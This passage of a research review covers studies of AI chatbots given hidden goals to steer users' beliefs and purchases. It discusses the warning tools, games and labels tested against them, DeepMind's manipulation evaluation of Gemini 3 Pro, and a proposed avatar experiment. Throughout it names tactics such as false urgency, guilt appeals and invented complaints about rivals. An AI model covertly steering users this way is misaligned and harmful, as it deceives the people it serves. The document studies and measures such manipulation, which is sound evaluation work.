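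Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the written reply to help by making people think. They suggest that writing may instead have taken attention away from the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention.

### Resistance without a measured rise in recognition

The dismissible warning made people more resistant, but they did not flag significantly more messages or report greater awareness afterwards. They rated the presence of manipulative tactics at 3.12 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.51 in the group without protection. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a warning works by helping people recognize persuasion.

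The measures may have missed some cases in which people recognized persuasion. Someone whose dog has just barked at a message has little reason to flag it as well, which could explain why flagging was lowest among people who had to reply to each warning.

The awareness ratings are harder to explain. People in the dismissible-warning group saw about 13 alerts on average, yet they did not report more manipulation than people who saw none. Perhaps they did not agree that a compliment or a change of topic was manipulative. The study may also have missed a modest increase because the groups were small, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude only that there was no large increase.

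If recognition did not rise, the bark must have worked in another way, perhaps by making people pause before deciding. A group whose dog barked at random moments would have tested this, but the experiment had none. The version that interrupted people more, by requiring a reply, was no more effective, which is some evidence against this explanation.

People may also have become more distrustful in general. A large loss of trust in all AI is unlikely, because trust in AI after the conversations did not differ significantly between the groups. But people could still have lost trust in this particular chatbot, or taken each warning as a hint that the researchers wanted them to refuse.

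The hotel choice is the best evidence that people did more than refuse, because they had to pick one of the two hotels. Half of the people without protection chose the more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13 percent of those with the dismissible warning (15 people versus 4). But people who simply avoided whatever the chatbot favored would also have chosen the cheaper, higher-rated hotel.

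Unanswered questions are unlikely to account for the result. Participants left 54 of the final decisions in the two conversations blank, and the researchers counted these as refusals. The 18-point difference also equals 54 decisions (18 percent of 300), so the blanks could explain all of it only if every one came from the warned group.

### False alarms and good advice

A warning that makes people reject bad advice may also make them reject good advice. Participants also made some choices after ordinary, helpful messages, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues do not report whether the warned groups followed the advice in these messages less often. Some of the 18-point reduction could therefore reflect a general reluctance to follow the chatbot's advice.

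False alarms were common enough for this to matter. In the dismissible-warning group, the dog on average barked at 4.1 of the 18 messages meant to be helpful and missed 1.3 of the 10 meant to be manipulative, so about a third of its alerts were for messages the researchers had not intended as manipulative. Most of these alerts were probably real errors, because human coders found manipulation in only 2 percent of the supposedly helpful messages they checked.

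False alarms would be a bigger problem with a chatbot that rarely manipulates people. Suppose only one message in 28 is manipulative and the monitor makes errors at the same rates:

- Correct alerts: 1 × 0.87 = 0.9
- False alerts: 27 × 0.23 = 6.2

About seven out of eight alerts would then be false. A user might learn to ignore the dog, or start to distrust a chatbot that mostly gives sound advice.

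### Showing the tactic and the hidden goal

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that explains much more. They had 488 US adults ask a chatbot for advice on a topic of their choice. The chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had secret instructions to steer them toward a harmful belief. For example, it might push someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions.

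About half of the participants used the chatbot with the DISARM interface. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that it could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a tagged reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might affect the user and the hidden incentive it might serve.

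People's beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale without DISARM, compared with 3.3 points with it. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95 percent confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). The full benefit could be larger, because the chatbot had replied three times before the first disclosure.

Unlike in the AI Watchdog experiment, recognition rose along with resistance. People with DISARM rated the advice as more biased (5.55 versus 4.30 out of 7) and trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.51 versus 5.02). But only 4.6 percent of their messages challenged its motives, while 28.4 percent disputed its claims and 40.5 percent showed no resistance. Counting only open objections would therefore miss much of the protection.

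The experiment tested DISARM only as a whole, so we don't know which part protected people. The opening notice alone might have provided much of the protection. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, revealing a chatbot's instructions before a conversation halved its persuasive effect.

DISARM also depends on access to the chatbot's own plan for each reply, from which it drew its tags. A company with a hidden motive would be unlikely to share that plan. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the text of 100 replies, its agreement with two human annotators was close to chance (kappa between 0.01 and 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

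The AI Watchdog's model did better, probably because its task was easier. The chatbot it monitored had instructions to produce clear examples of five tactics, while the chatbot in the DISARM experiment drew on 17.

Smith and colleagues did not test DISARM with an honest chatbot, so they could not measure how much good advice it would lead people to reject. After all participants had learned about the manipulation, those who had used DISARM showed one sign of wider distrust. Their belief that AI assistants in general have users' best interests in mind had fallen about a third of a standard deviation further than other participants'.

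### Teaching people about voice assistants

Training does not require software that can detect manipulation. In *The impact of persuasion literacy training on anthropomorphization, privacy, and self-determined interactions*, Markus, Baumann and Pfister (2025) evaluated two online modules about voice assistants such as Alexa, each about 25 minutes long. Thirty-six students completed a module on why people respond to technology as if it were human, and 34 students completed one on persuasive design features and ways to resist them.

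The students answered the same questions before and after the training, on five-point scales. Their awareness that voice assistants may try to persuade them or sell them things rose from 2.75 to 3.21 with the first module and from 2.98 to 3.73 with the second. Their trust in the assistants fell with both modules.

Neither module made students feel better able to resist persuasion. After the first, they were less confident that they could avoid being influenced (3.42 before, 3.00 after). They may have become more realistic, but the study did not measure behavior, so it cannot show whether they became harder to persuade. It also had no control group, and students who have just read that voice assistants persuade people are likely to agree when asked.

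### Playing a language model in training

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether training affects people's choices. They created LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player plays a language model being trained. Players predict the next word in a text, imitate sample answers, and then choose between two answers to earn a reward. Some of the examples involve persuasion, such as writing messages about losing weight.

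The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to play the game or watch a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to one of three AI agents. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another tried to get money without naming a specific cause, and the third recommended hotels, some marked "Featured". Participants knew that the payments were simulated.

| What the agent wanted | Succeeded after the video | Succeeded after LLMimic |
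|---|---|---|
| A donation to Save the Children | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Money for no specific cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| A booking at the hotel it promoted | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three combined | 59.4% | 48.2% |

Fan and colleagues report the combined effect as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of persuasion in the two groups. In the video group, the agents persuaded 79 people and failed with 54, for odds of 79 / 54 = 1.46. In the LLMimic group, they persuaded 68 and failed with 73, for odds of 68 / 73 = 0.93. The odds ratio is therefore 0.93 / 1.46 = 0.64, or 0.58 after adjustment for factors such as education and experience with AI (p = .045).

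The adjusted odds of an agent persuading someone were therefore 42 percent lower, but the success rate fell by only about 11 percentage points, or roughly a fifth. The evidence is fairly weak, since the adjusted result was only just significant and no scenario showed a significant effect on its own.

People who played LLMimic rated their own knowledge of AI higher, but neither this increase nor trust in AI statistically explained why they were harder to persuade. In the AI Watchdog experiment, too, people became more resistant, but the measures that researchers expected to explain the change did not explain it.

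Because one agent was collecting for a real charity, the study gives some idea of how training affects responses to a legitimate appeal. Fewer people donated after LLMimic, but those who did gave more on average ($71.81 versus $62.54). Multiplying the share who paid by the average payment gives the amount per participant:

- Charity: $47 after the video and $50 after LLMimic
- No specific cause: $20 after the video and $11 after LLMimic

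By this calculation, LLMimic reduced payments to the dubious agent without reducing the total for the charity. This would be the ideal result for a training program, but the evidence is only suggestive because just 11 people in each group paid the dubious agent, and the money was simulated, which made it easy to be generous.

A much shorter intervention may also work. The experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning that people read before talking to a persuasive model. In the second experiment, one group also learned the model's specific motives.

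### Labels that identify the speaker

Labeling a message as AI-generated is easier than providing any of these protections, but it does not seem to make people more resistant to persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and others saw no label. The messages shifted opinions by an average of 9.74 percentage points, with no significant difference between the labels.

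Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested an AI label based on the European Union's official design. It did not help either, but people in that experiment already knew they were talking to an AI. Readers of the policy messages could not easily have known who wrote them without a label, so people may not consider AI authorship a reason to reject an argument.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to tell users that they are interacting with an AI. People may have a right to know this, but the rule is unlikely to protect them from persuasion.

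### Which information helps, and at what cost

The protections give people different information. The AI Watchdog's warning both draws attention to a particular moment and identifies the suspected tactic.

| What people learn | Example | Change in persuasion | Cost in needless distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | AI label | No clear change | Probably small, since people remained as open to the message |
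| Who pays | "Sponsored" label on a chatbot's book recommendations | 61.2% to 55.5% chose a sponsored book (not significant) | Unknown |
| What the agent wants | The chatbot's instructions | Opinion shift of 13.1 points to 6.3 | Unknown |
| Which tactic is in use, and why | DISARM | Belief shift of 15.3 points to 3.3 | Less faith in the motives of AI assistants in general |
| That this moment calls for care | AI Watchdog's dismissible warning | 71.7% to 53.7% followed suggestions | About four false alerts per person, with unknown effects on good advice |
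| How language models learn | LLMimic | 59.4% to 48.2% did what the agent wanted | Possibly fewer donors to a real charity |

The figures cannot be compared directly because the tasks and measures differed, but information about an agent's goal or actions seems to help users more than information about who is speaking or paying. This fits the research on sponsored content, in which labels lowered opinions of a brand mainly when readers understood the content was meant to persuade them.

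AI Watchdog and LLMimic have the best evidence of changing people's choices, though the choices in both experiments had no real consequences. DISARM and the disclosure of a chatbot's instructions changed beliefs or opinions, but those changes may not carry over to behavior.

The harms of warnings are less certain than the benefits because almost every experiment used only a chatbot that was trying to steer people. A warning helps a runner if it leads her to ignore her chatbot's praise for a sponsor's foam sole. But if it also makes her ignore correct advice to replace her worn shoes, she may injure her knee. Researchers could measure both effects by giving the same warning to people with an honest chatbot and people with a manipulative one.

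## Google DeepMind's test for harmful manipulation

Warnings and training leave users to defend themselves, but a developer can also test a model before release to measure how often it manipulates people and how much it influences them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes such a test, which Google DeepMind ran on its model Gemini 3 Pro. The test involved 10,101 participants across nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

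### Propensity and efficacy

The test builds on El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between process harm and outcome harm. They hold that manipulation always causes process harm, even if the person keeps her opinion. It causes outcome harm only if it changes what she believes or does in a way that is bad for her. The researchers measured a proxy for each kind of harm.

The researchers measured process harm by propensity, the share of the model's replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics. The tactics were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, vilifying an out-group, making people doubt the information around them, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The researchers measured outcome harm by efficacy, how much more often people changed their beliefs or took an action after talking to the model than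 people in a comparison group did.

Efficacy is a rough measure of harm. Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy because people may respond to fair arguments as well as to manipulation. Changing someone's mind may also be harmless, since the model argued for either side of each choice, such as a safer or a riskier investment. The researchers kept the stakes low because causing participants real harm would be unethical.

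### One participant's session

Suppose the runner joins the US policy experiment, and the software assigns her the question of whether local police should use live facial recognition in public spaces. She rates her support at 40 out of 100, so she is mildly opposed. If the software assigns her the side in favor, one of three things happens next:

- **Explicit steering:** She chats with Gemini 3 Pro, which has a hidden goal of winning her support and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
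- **Non-explicit steering:** She chats with the same model, which has the same hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. It also has orders not to deceive her or invent misinformation.
- **Information cards:** She does not talk to an AI. Instead, she turns over six cards, each with an argument for the policy.

Each chat lasts at least five exchanges. Afterwards she rates her support again, this time at 75. She has crossed the midpoint toward the model's side, so the researchers count her as having changed sides.

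The researchers then ask the participant whether she would anonymously sign a petition for the policy, and whether she would donate part of her $3 bonus to an organization that campaigns for it. The organization does not exist, but she cannot look it up because the rules forbid leaving the browser window. The session ends with a survey and a debriefing that includes a video and a compulsory quiz.

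The other two subjects followed the same pattern. In finance, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a $1 bonus on their plan. In health, they chose between two invented supplements. One was stronger, but its side effects were either more numerous or less certain. They could ask to consult a health adviser or give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

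People who already leaned toward the model's side could not change sides, so the researchers checked whether their views became stronger. This test was harder to pass. Moving from 49 to 51 counted as changing sides, but someone who started at 60 had to reach at least 80, halfway to 100, for their view to count as stronger.

### Results by subject

The table shows the share of each group with each outcome, calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the card group.

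| | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | |
| Changed sides | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Strengthened their view | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Signed the petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Changed sides | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Strengthened their view | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
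| Staked the bonus | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
| **Health** | | | |
| Changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Strengthened their view | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The paper reports these differences as odds ratios, which can make them seem larger than they are. In finance, the odds ratio for changing sides after explicit steering is about 3.4, but the share of people who changed sides did not quite double.

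The model changed people's behavior less than their beliefs. The clearest effect on behavior involving money was in finance, where the share of people who staked their bonus was 8 to 10 percentage points higher than in the card group. But each person staked it on their own final plan, so this may reflect confidence in the plan rather than agreement with the model.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. Much of that ranking depends on the cards, which strengthened the views of 58 percent of people in health but only 17 percent in finance. The model was therefore compared with a much lower baseline in finance. Among people who experienced explicit steering, views became stronger more often in health (59 percent) than in finance (49 percent). More of them also changed sides in health than in public policy.

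The researchers acknowledge that the cards could explain part of the difference, and suggest that the way the cards were presented mattered. They presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, the finance cards as the views of market analysts, and the policy cards as summaries of top Google Search results. Participants may have found the reviews more appealing. If so, the interface framing of the comparison group's cards affected how effective the AI appeared.

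In health, the model that wasn't instructed to manipulate strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. The researchers think its built-in safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Participants rated this version more repetitive in health than in policy (4.25 versus 3.22 out of 5) and much less knowledgeable (2.78 versus 4.32).

### More manipulation, few more changed minds

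The researchers measured propensity only in the policy conversations, where an AI model judged the replies. Explicit steering raised the share of replies with a manipulative tactic from 8.8 to 30.3 percent. But the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46 to 49 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Across all three subjects, explicit steering did significantly better than non-explicit steering in 3 of 12 comparisons, all of them on beliefs rather than actions.

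When the model appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to move toward its position or act on it. They were more likely to change their beliefs when it vilified a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of tests. A model may also appeal to guilt when someone isn't persuaded, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

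The link may also look weak because the judge often misread the tactics, which would hide part of any real connection between tactics and changed minds. The judge was right 94.8 percent of the time on clear examples, but it matched human labels only 57.3 percent of the time on a set of difficult cases. Its agreement with experts on a small sample was also low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

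Much of the persuasion probably came from ordinary one-sided argument. Even with explicit steering, about 70 percent of the replies contained none of the eight tactics, according to the judge. Giving the model a hidden goal seems to have been enough to make it persuasive, and telling it to manipulate added little.

Akbulut and colleagues found little evidence that manipulative tactics reliably predict changed minds. Such a link, they note, would let developers estimate a model's influence from its replies alone. Without it, developers have to measure propensity and efficacy separately, since a model could be very persuasive even if it rarely manipulates, or could manipulate often and wrong its users without convincing them.

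### Differences between countries

Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more likely to take the actions offered in health and policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. UK and US participants differed from each other in 5 of the 12 comparisons listed in the appendix.

The researchers conclude that developers should test models in the countries where people will use them. This is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The analysis pooled all the conditions, apparently including the cards, so it shows that people in different countries responded differently to the whole task, not that the chatbot's advantage over the cards varied by country. The policies also differed. Indian participants considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers,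 while British participants considered school taxes, high-speed rail and facial recognition.

### A chat window compared with cards

All participants who encountered the AI typed in a chat window, while the comparison group turned over cards, so the measured effect combines the model's persuasion with the change of format. People in a chat can ask about their own concerns, while a card gives every reader the same text. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the back-and-forth may have helped people engage with the technical details in finance. If so, part of the apparent effect of manipulation came from explaining the material better.

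The design is defensible because people who wanted to manipulate others with Gemini would probably use a chat too, so the combined effect of the chat and the words is closer to the real risk than the effect of the words alone. Cards with one-sided arguments are also a stricter comparison than no information. But a result about the combined effect applies only to Gemini in a chat. The same model might be more or less persuasive as a voice assistant, an avatar or a companion.

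The comparison between explicit and non-explicit steering avoids the problem because both groups used the same window. It can show the effect of the extra instructions, but not how much of the chatbot's overall advantage came from the chat. The e-book study doesn't answer that question either. It found no clear effect of a neutral chat, but it did not test whether a chat makes persuasion more effective.

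### Two studies that compared chats with chats

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) updates the UK AI Security Institute's persuasion study, in which AI raised more donations than professional canvassers, now by a factor of just over three. In the experiments on political opinions, the comparison group also had a conversation, chatting with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. AI persuaders moved people 13.9 points further on a 100-point scale than these neutral chats did, a difference that simply talking to a chatbot cannot explain.

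Human persuaders used the same text chat, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Elite debaters moved people 8.3 points. After about eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters moved people 9.7 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also slowed one version of the AI to the debaters' pace and had it write messages about as long as theirs. This version averaged 55 words per message and took 92 seconds to reply, while the ordinary version averaged 294 words and replied in less than a second. The slower version's effect was 4.2 points smaller, which put it level with the coached debaters. Participants rated it 7.5 points out of 100 more humanlike, but thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less.

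This is a rare test of an interface feature, but it does not isolate the interface, because shorter messages also left room for fewer arguments. Checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Seeming more human did not make up for this loss of information, which the researchers think explains the weaker effect.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advisers with hidden goals in financial and emotional situations, and it also used the same chat page for every adviser. Participants talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns. In the financial situations, 61.4 percent shifted toward a harmful option when the adviser secretly promoted one, compared with 28.3 percent when it was neutral.

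After talking to the neutral adviser, 31.7 percent of people moved to the best option or became surer of it, compared with 5.3 percent after talking to the manipulative one. The format cannot explain this gap. But the neutral adviser was trying to help people find the best option, so the gap reflects both the effect of bad advice and the loss of good advice.

Giving the manipulative adviser a list of established strategies made no significant difference to people's decisions, which matches the DeepMind result. However, the adviser without the list also had instructions to consider each user's vulnerabilities, so it was not free of manipulation.

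| | AI under test | Comparison group | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Chat with a hidden goal | One-sided cards | The model's persuasion plus the chat format |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Chat that argues for a policy | Chat about a neutral topic | Persuasion within a chat |
| Sabour and colleagues | Chat with a hidden goal | Chat with a helpful adviser | Hidden steering compared with honest advice |

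### Whether people noticed

The DeepMind paper's appendices list no survey question about whether participants noticed an attempt to manipulate them. Besides rating the chatbot, participants answered questions about their AI skills and their attitudes toward AI, and those in the finance and health parts of the study also answered questions about those subjects. The closest measures of recognition are two ratings, from 1 to 5, of whether the chatbot gave "a balanced and objective perspective" and whether its main priority was to help participants make the best decision for themselves.

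In the policy conversations, participants gave the chatbot an average balance rating of 3.70 with non-explicit steering and 3.50 with explicit steering. Their average ratings of whether it put the user first were 3.64 and 3.50, respectively. Participants in both groups tended to agree that the chatbot was balanced, even though it argued for one side. Explicit steering tripled the rate of manipulative tactics but lowered the balance rating by only about 0.16 standard deviations.

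These figures suggest that many people did not see the bias, but a user could know that a chatbot favored one side and still find it fair. In health, participants rated the chatbot as less balanced (2.48 and 2.64), and it also had the smallest advantage over the cards. This may be because people resist persuasion when they recognize it. But participants also found the health chatbot less helpful and less enjoyable, so they may just have disliked it.

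Sabour and colleagues have better evidence of recognition, because some participants mentioned an ulterior motive without being asked about one. When the researchers asked for overall impressions of the financial advisers, nobody with the neutral adviser mentioned an ulterior motive. Five of the 38 people with the manipulative adviser did (13.2 percent), as did 11 of the 38 whose adviser also had the list of strategies (28.9 percent). In the emotional situations, the share was below 10 percent for every adviser.

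The true shares are probably higher, because some people may have noticed something and not mentioned it. The strategies may have made the steering more noticeable without making it more effective, though the difference between the two manipulative advisers was not statistically significant.

Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study rated whether their partner had "lied or made things up". These ratings were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). The participants seem to have been poor at spotting misinformation, which is a different skill from recognizing that someone wants to change their minds.

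### How far the DeepMind results reach

Akbulut and colleagues list several limits. An online experiment differs from ordinary life, and nobody in this one suffered real harm. The test covers conversations between one person and one model, so it provides little evidence about manipulation of groups or about people who use AI to write propaganda. The researchers did not study highly personalized tactics aimed at vulnerable people, and they name mental health, companionship and romance as settings that may also need tests.

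Google DeepMind also restricted its test to text and left audio and video to future research. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the same limit, but cite a study of political messages in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text. That study compared prepared messages, so its result may not apply to an avatar that can respond to the user.

Another limit is that the DeepMind team measured beliefs and actions in the same session as the conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their own participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their AI conversations, the effect among those who answered had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A test that ends with the session can greatly overstate a single conversation's lasting effect on beliefs, although someone who has already moved her savings may not move them back.

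### Google's threshold for manipulation

Google uses the results in its decisions about releasing models. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for managing severe risks from its most advanced models. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the category covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

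The rules set a "critical capability level" for each risk, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google takes precautions. A lower alert threshold is meant to warn the company before a model reaches that level. If a model reaches the critical level for manipulation, Google has to judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to the public.

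Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model did not reach the critical level or the alert threshold for manipulation. The model was more effective at manipulation than the comparison without AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. Google calls both the critical level and its assessment exploratory.

Comparing models with one another reduces the problem with the cards, because the format cannot explain a difference between two models that Google tests in the same chat window against the same cards. But if a voice or a face makes both models more persuasive, the comparison would not show it. Google could then increase a model's influence by giving it a new interface, while its score stayed the same.

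The company also bases this assessment on outcome harm because its framework covers model capabilities. Efficacy matters more to the decision than propensity. A model that appealed to guilt in a third of its replies could stay below the threshold if people ignored those appeals.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* classifies manipulation as a misuse risk, meaning that someone deliberately uses a model to cause large-scale harm. It also introduces "tracked" levels for less extreme but still significant risks in areas such as chemical and biological weapons, but not yet for manipulation. A shopping assistant that steers many people toward slightly worse products would probably fall well below the level of harm the framework is designed to catch.

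### Other developers and EU law

OpenAI and Anthropic also address persuasion or manipulation in public documents. Akbulut and colleagues cite the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and Anthropic's 2024 research on measuring how persuasive its models are. Rules for a model's behavior mainly concern propensity, while tests of persuasiveness concern efficacy. Neither is a threshold that triggers safeguards before a release. Anthropic also reports on misuse after release, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite its September 2026 threat report among their evidence that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI for two-way text conversations.

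EU rules focus on outcomes, according to Akbulut and colleagues. Article 5 of the AI Act bans practices such as using subliminal techniques or exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only when they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results.

The DeepMind team chose a broader definition. They argue that an attempt at manipulation can wrong a person even if it fails, and that small harms to many people can add up to a large harm to society. Developers can also observe a model's behavior before release more easily than they can predict the harm it will cause.

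An experiment of this kind could show that a chatbot changes people's financial choices, but it could not establish a breach of Article 5 on its own, because researchers cannot ethically cause significant harm to test for it. A regulator would still have to show that similar changes outside the experiment are likely to cause significant harm, and that the product people use resembles the chat window in the test.

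## How to test the interface in a manipulation evaluation

To find out whether a face or a voice makes a model's manipulation more effective, researchers would have to run the same model in two interfaces and, in each one, compare a manipulative agent with a non-manipulative one. For example, a developer could do this with the task of choosing running shoes.

### Four groups of shoppers

Each participant tells an AI agent how and where they run, then picks one of five shoes of similar price and quality. Software secretly picks one of the five at random as the target, so on average the target is no better than the others. One participant in 50 receives the shoes they picked, which gives everyone a reason to choose carefully.

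Half of the participants type to the agent in a plain text window, and the other half speak with a talking avatar. Within each half, the agent gets one of two instructions. The neutral instruction is to help the user compare the shoes. The manipulative instruction is to get the user to pick the target through tactics such as false urgency and invented complaints about the other shoes, without revealing this goal. Researchers randomly assign each participant to one of these four groups, or cells.

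The same version of the model writes the replies in all four cells, using the same facts about the shoes and following the same rules on wording. For example, no reply may exceed 80 words or contain a bulleted list, which is awkward to say aloud. Without such rules, the text agent might write longer replies with more arguments, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a difference came from the arguments or the interface. The agent also mentions the target first in every cell, as the neutral chatbot in the e-book study showed the sponsored book first.

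### Subtracting one effect from another

The quantity of interest is the interaction, which is the effect of manipulation with the avatar minus its effect in text:

(avatar manipulative − avatar neutral) − (text manipulative − text neutral)

The percentages in this table are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Share who pick the target shoe (invented) | Neutral | Manipulative | Effect of manipulation |
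|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22% | 42% | 20 points |
| Talking avatar | 32% | 52% | 20 points |

The interaction is 20 − 20 = 0, so the avatar does not make manipulation more effective. A team that tested only the manipulative agents would have seen 52 percent with the avatar and 42 percent without it, and might have concluded that it does. The avatar also adds 10 points when the agent is neutral, perhaps because people remember the first shoe they hear about. That effect matters for shop design, but it gives a manipulator no extra advantage. The interaction can't be calculated for the e-book study because it lacked one of the four cells.

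If 62 percent had picked the target after talking to the manipulative avatar, the interaction would be 10 points, and the text test would understate the risk. If only 42 percent had picked it, the interaction would be −10 points, as one would expect if the avatar put people on guard.

The result also depends on the scale. Google DeepMind reports odds ratios. On that scale, the invented percentages make the avatar appear to weaken manipulation, which multiplies the odds of picking the target by 2.6 in text but by 2.3 with the avatar. Because the same percentages can give a different result on another scale, researchers should choose the scale before they see the data. Salvi and colleagues analyzed their results in percentage points, which are easier to translate into numbers of people.

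### How many people the test needs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. The number of people needed depends on how much a yes-or-no outcome varies by chance. This variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who pick the target. It averages about 0.22 across the four invented percentages.

To detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two groups, such as the two text cells, each group needs:

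(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.22 / 0.10² = 7.84 × 0.44 / 0.01 ≈ 345 people

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The 2 is there because both groups contribute chance variation. All four cells contribute to the interaction, so the 2 becomes a 4:

7.84 × 4 × 0.22 / 0.01 ≈ 690 people in each cell

The two-group comparison needs 690 people in total. Testing the interaction needs 2,760, four times as many, because it has twice as many cells and each must be twice as large. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test two treatments at once. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) quotes Byar's observation that estimates of interactions have four times the variance of estimates of the separate effects.

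Salvi and colleagues planned for about 400 people per condition to detect a difference of roughly 10 points. If they had filled the missing condition with another 400 people, they could have reliably detected an interaction only if it was about 13 points or larger.

Even with 690 people per cell, an estimate of zero would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about -7 to 7 points. The developer could rule out that the avatar adds 10 points to the effect of manipulation, but not that it adds 5. Reliably detecting an interaction of 5 points would need about 11,000 people, slightly more than Google DeepMind recruited for all nine of its experiments.

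### Changing only the avatar

A talking avatar has a voice as well as a face, so comparing it with a text window would not show which feature mattered. The beluga study by Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn has the same limitation. Adding a voice-only condition would help by letting researchers compare text with voice and voice with avatar. It would bring the design to six cells and 4,140 people.

*An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* describes Deskmate, software for comparing a voice AI with and without an avatar. Deskmate captures the AI's audio and moves an avatar's mouth in time with it, without changing the voice or the replies. Researchers can show no avatar, a still one or a moving one. A version for online experiments randomly assigns people to these conditions and hides the avatar during the questionnaires, so that everyone sees the same screen while answering.

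Deskmate has drawbacks for a manipulation evaluation. Its developers have not yet tested it in a user study. The avatar's expressions follow the rhythm of the speech rather than its meaning, so it could look cheerful while warning about knee injuries. Deskmate also does not record conversations. An AI developer running the evaluation would have to connect Deskmate to its own model, where the developer can set the secret instructions and, with the participants' consent, keep transcripts.

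Conversations can differ between interfaces even when the model is the same. If people tell an avatar more about their injuries than they would tell a text window, the agent can use those details in its replies. The experiment then measures the total effect of the avatar, including any change in what both sides say. This is the right measure for judging risk, because users would have those altered conversations too. Researchers could isolate the effect of the face by playing the same recorded sales pitch to everyone, but participants could not then ask the agent questions.

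The Deskmate paper warns against correcting for such differences afterwards, for example by comparing only people who found the conversation equally interesting, because the avatar may itself have affected their interest. Adjusting for interest would undo the benefit of random assignment.

Researchers can check the agent's instructions before they recruit participants. In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) sent the same four messages from an imaginary patient to ChatGPT, which played a robot encouraging the patient to attend physiotherapy. Only the information in ChatGPT's instructions varied, so differences between its replies could not come from the patient's messages. The shoe company's developer could likewise send identical customer messages to the agents in all four cells. If the avatar's version uses more flattery in this check, the rules on wording have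 failed.

### What the Knowledge-based Persuasion Model adds

Vonschallen and colleagues advise researchers either to vary an AI agent's appearance, embodiment and underlying system on purpose, or to document and control for them. In their Knowledge-based Persuasion Model, an agent's knowledge of itself, the user and the situation shapes how it tries to persuade, and its behavior shapes the user's response. The agent's appearance and embodiment are part of the surrounding context, along with the task and even the temperature of the room.

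In a first test with 113 people, a GPT-4 agent was more persuasive when it had information about the user or the decision. An avatar that gets people to say more about themselves could therefore make manipulation more effective, even if its face is no more convincing to them than text.

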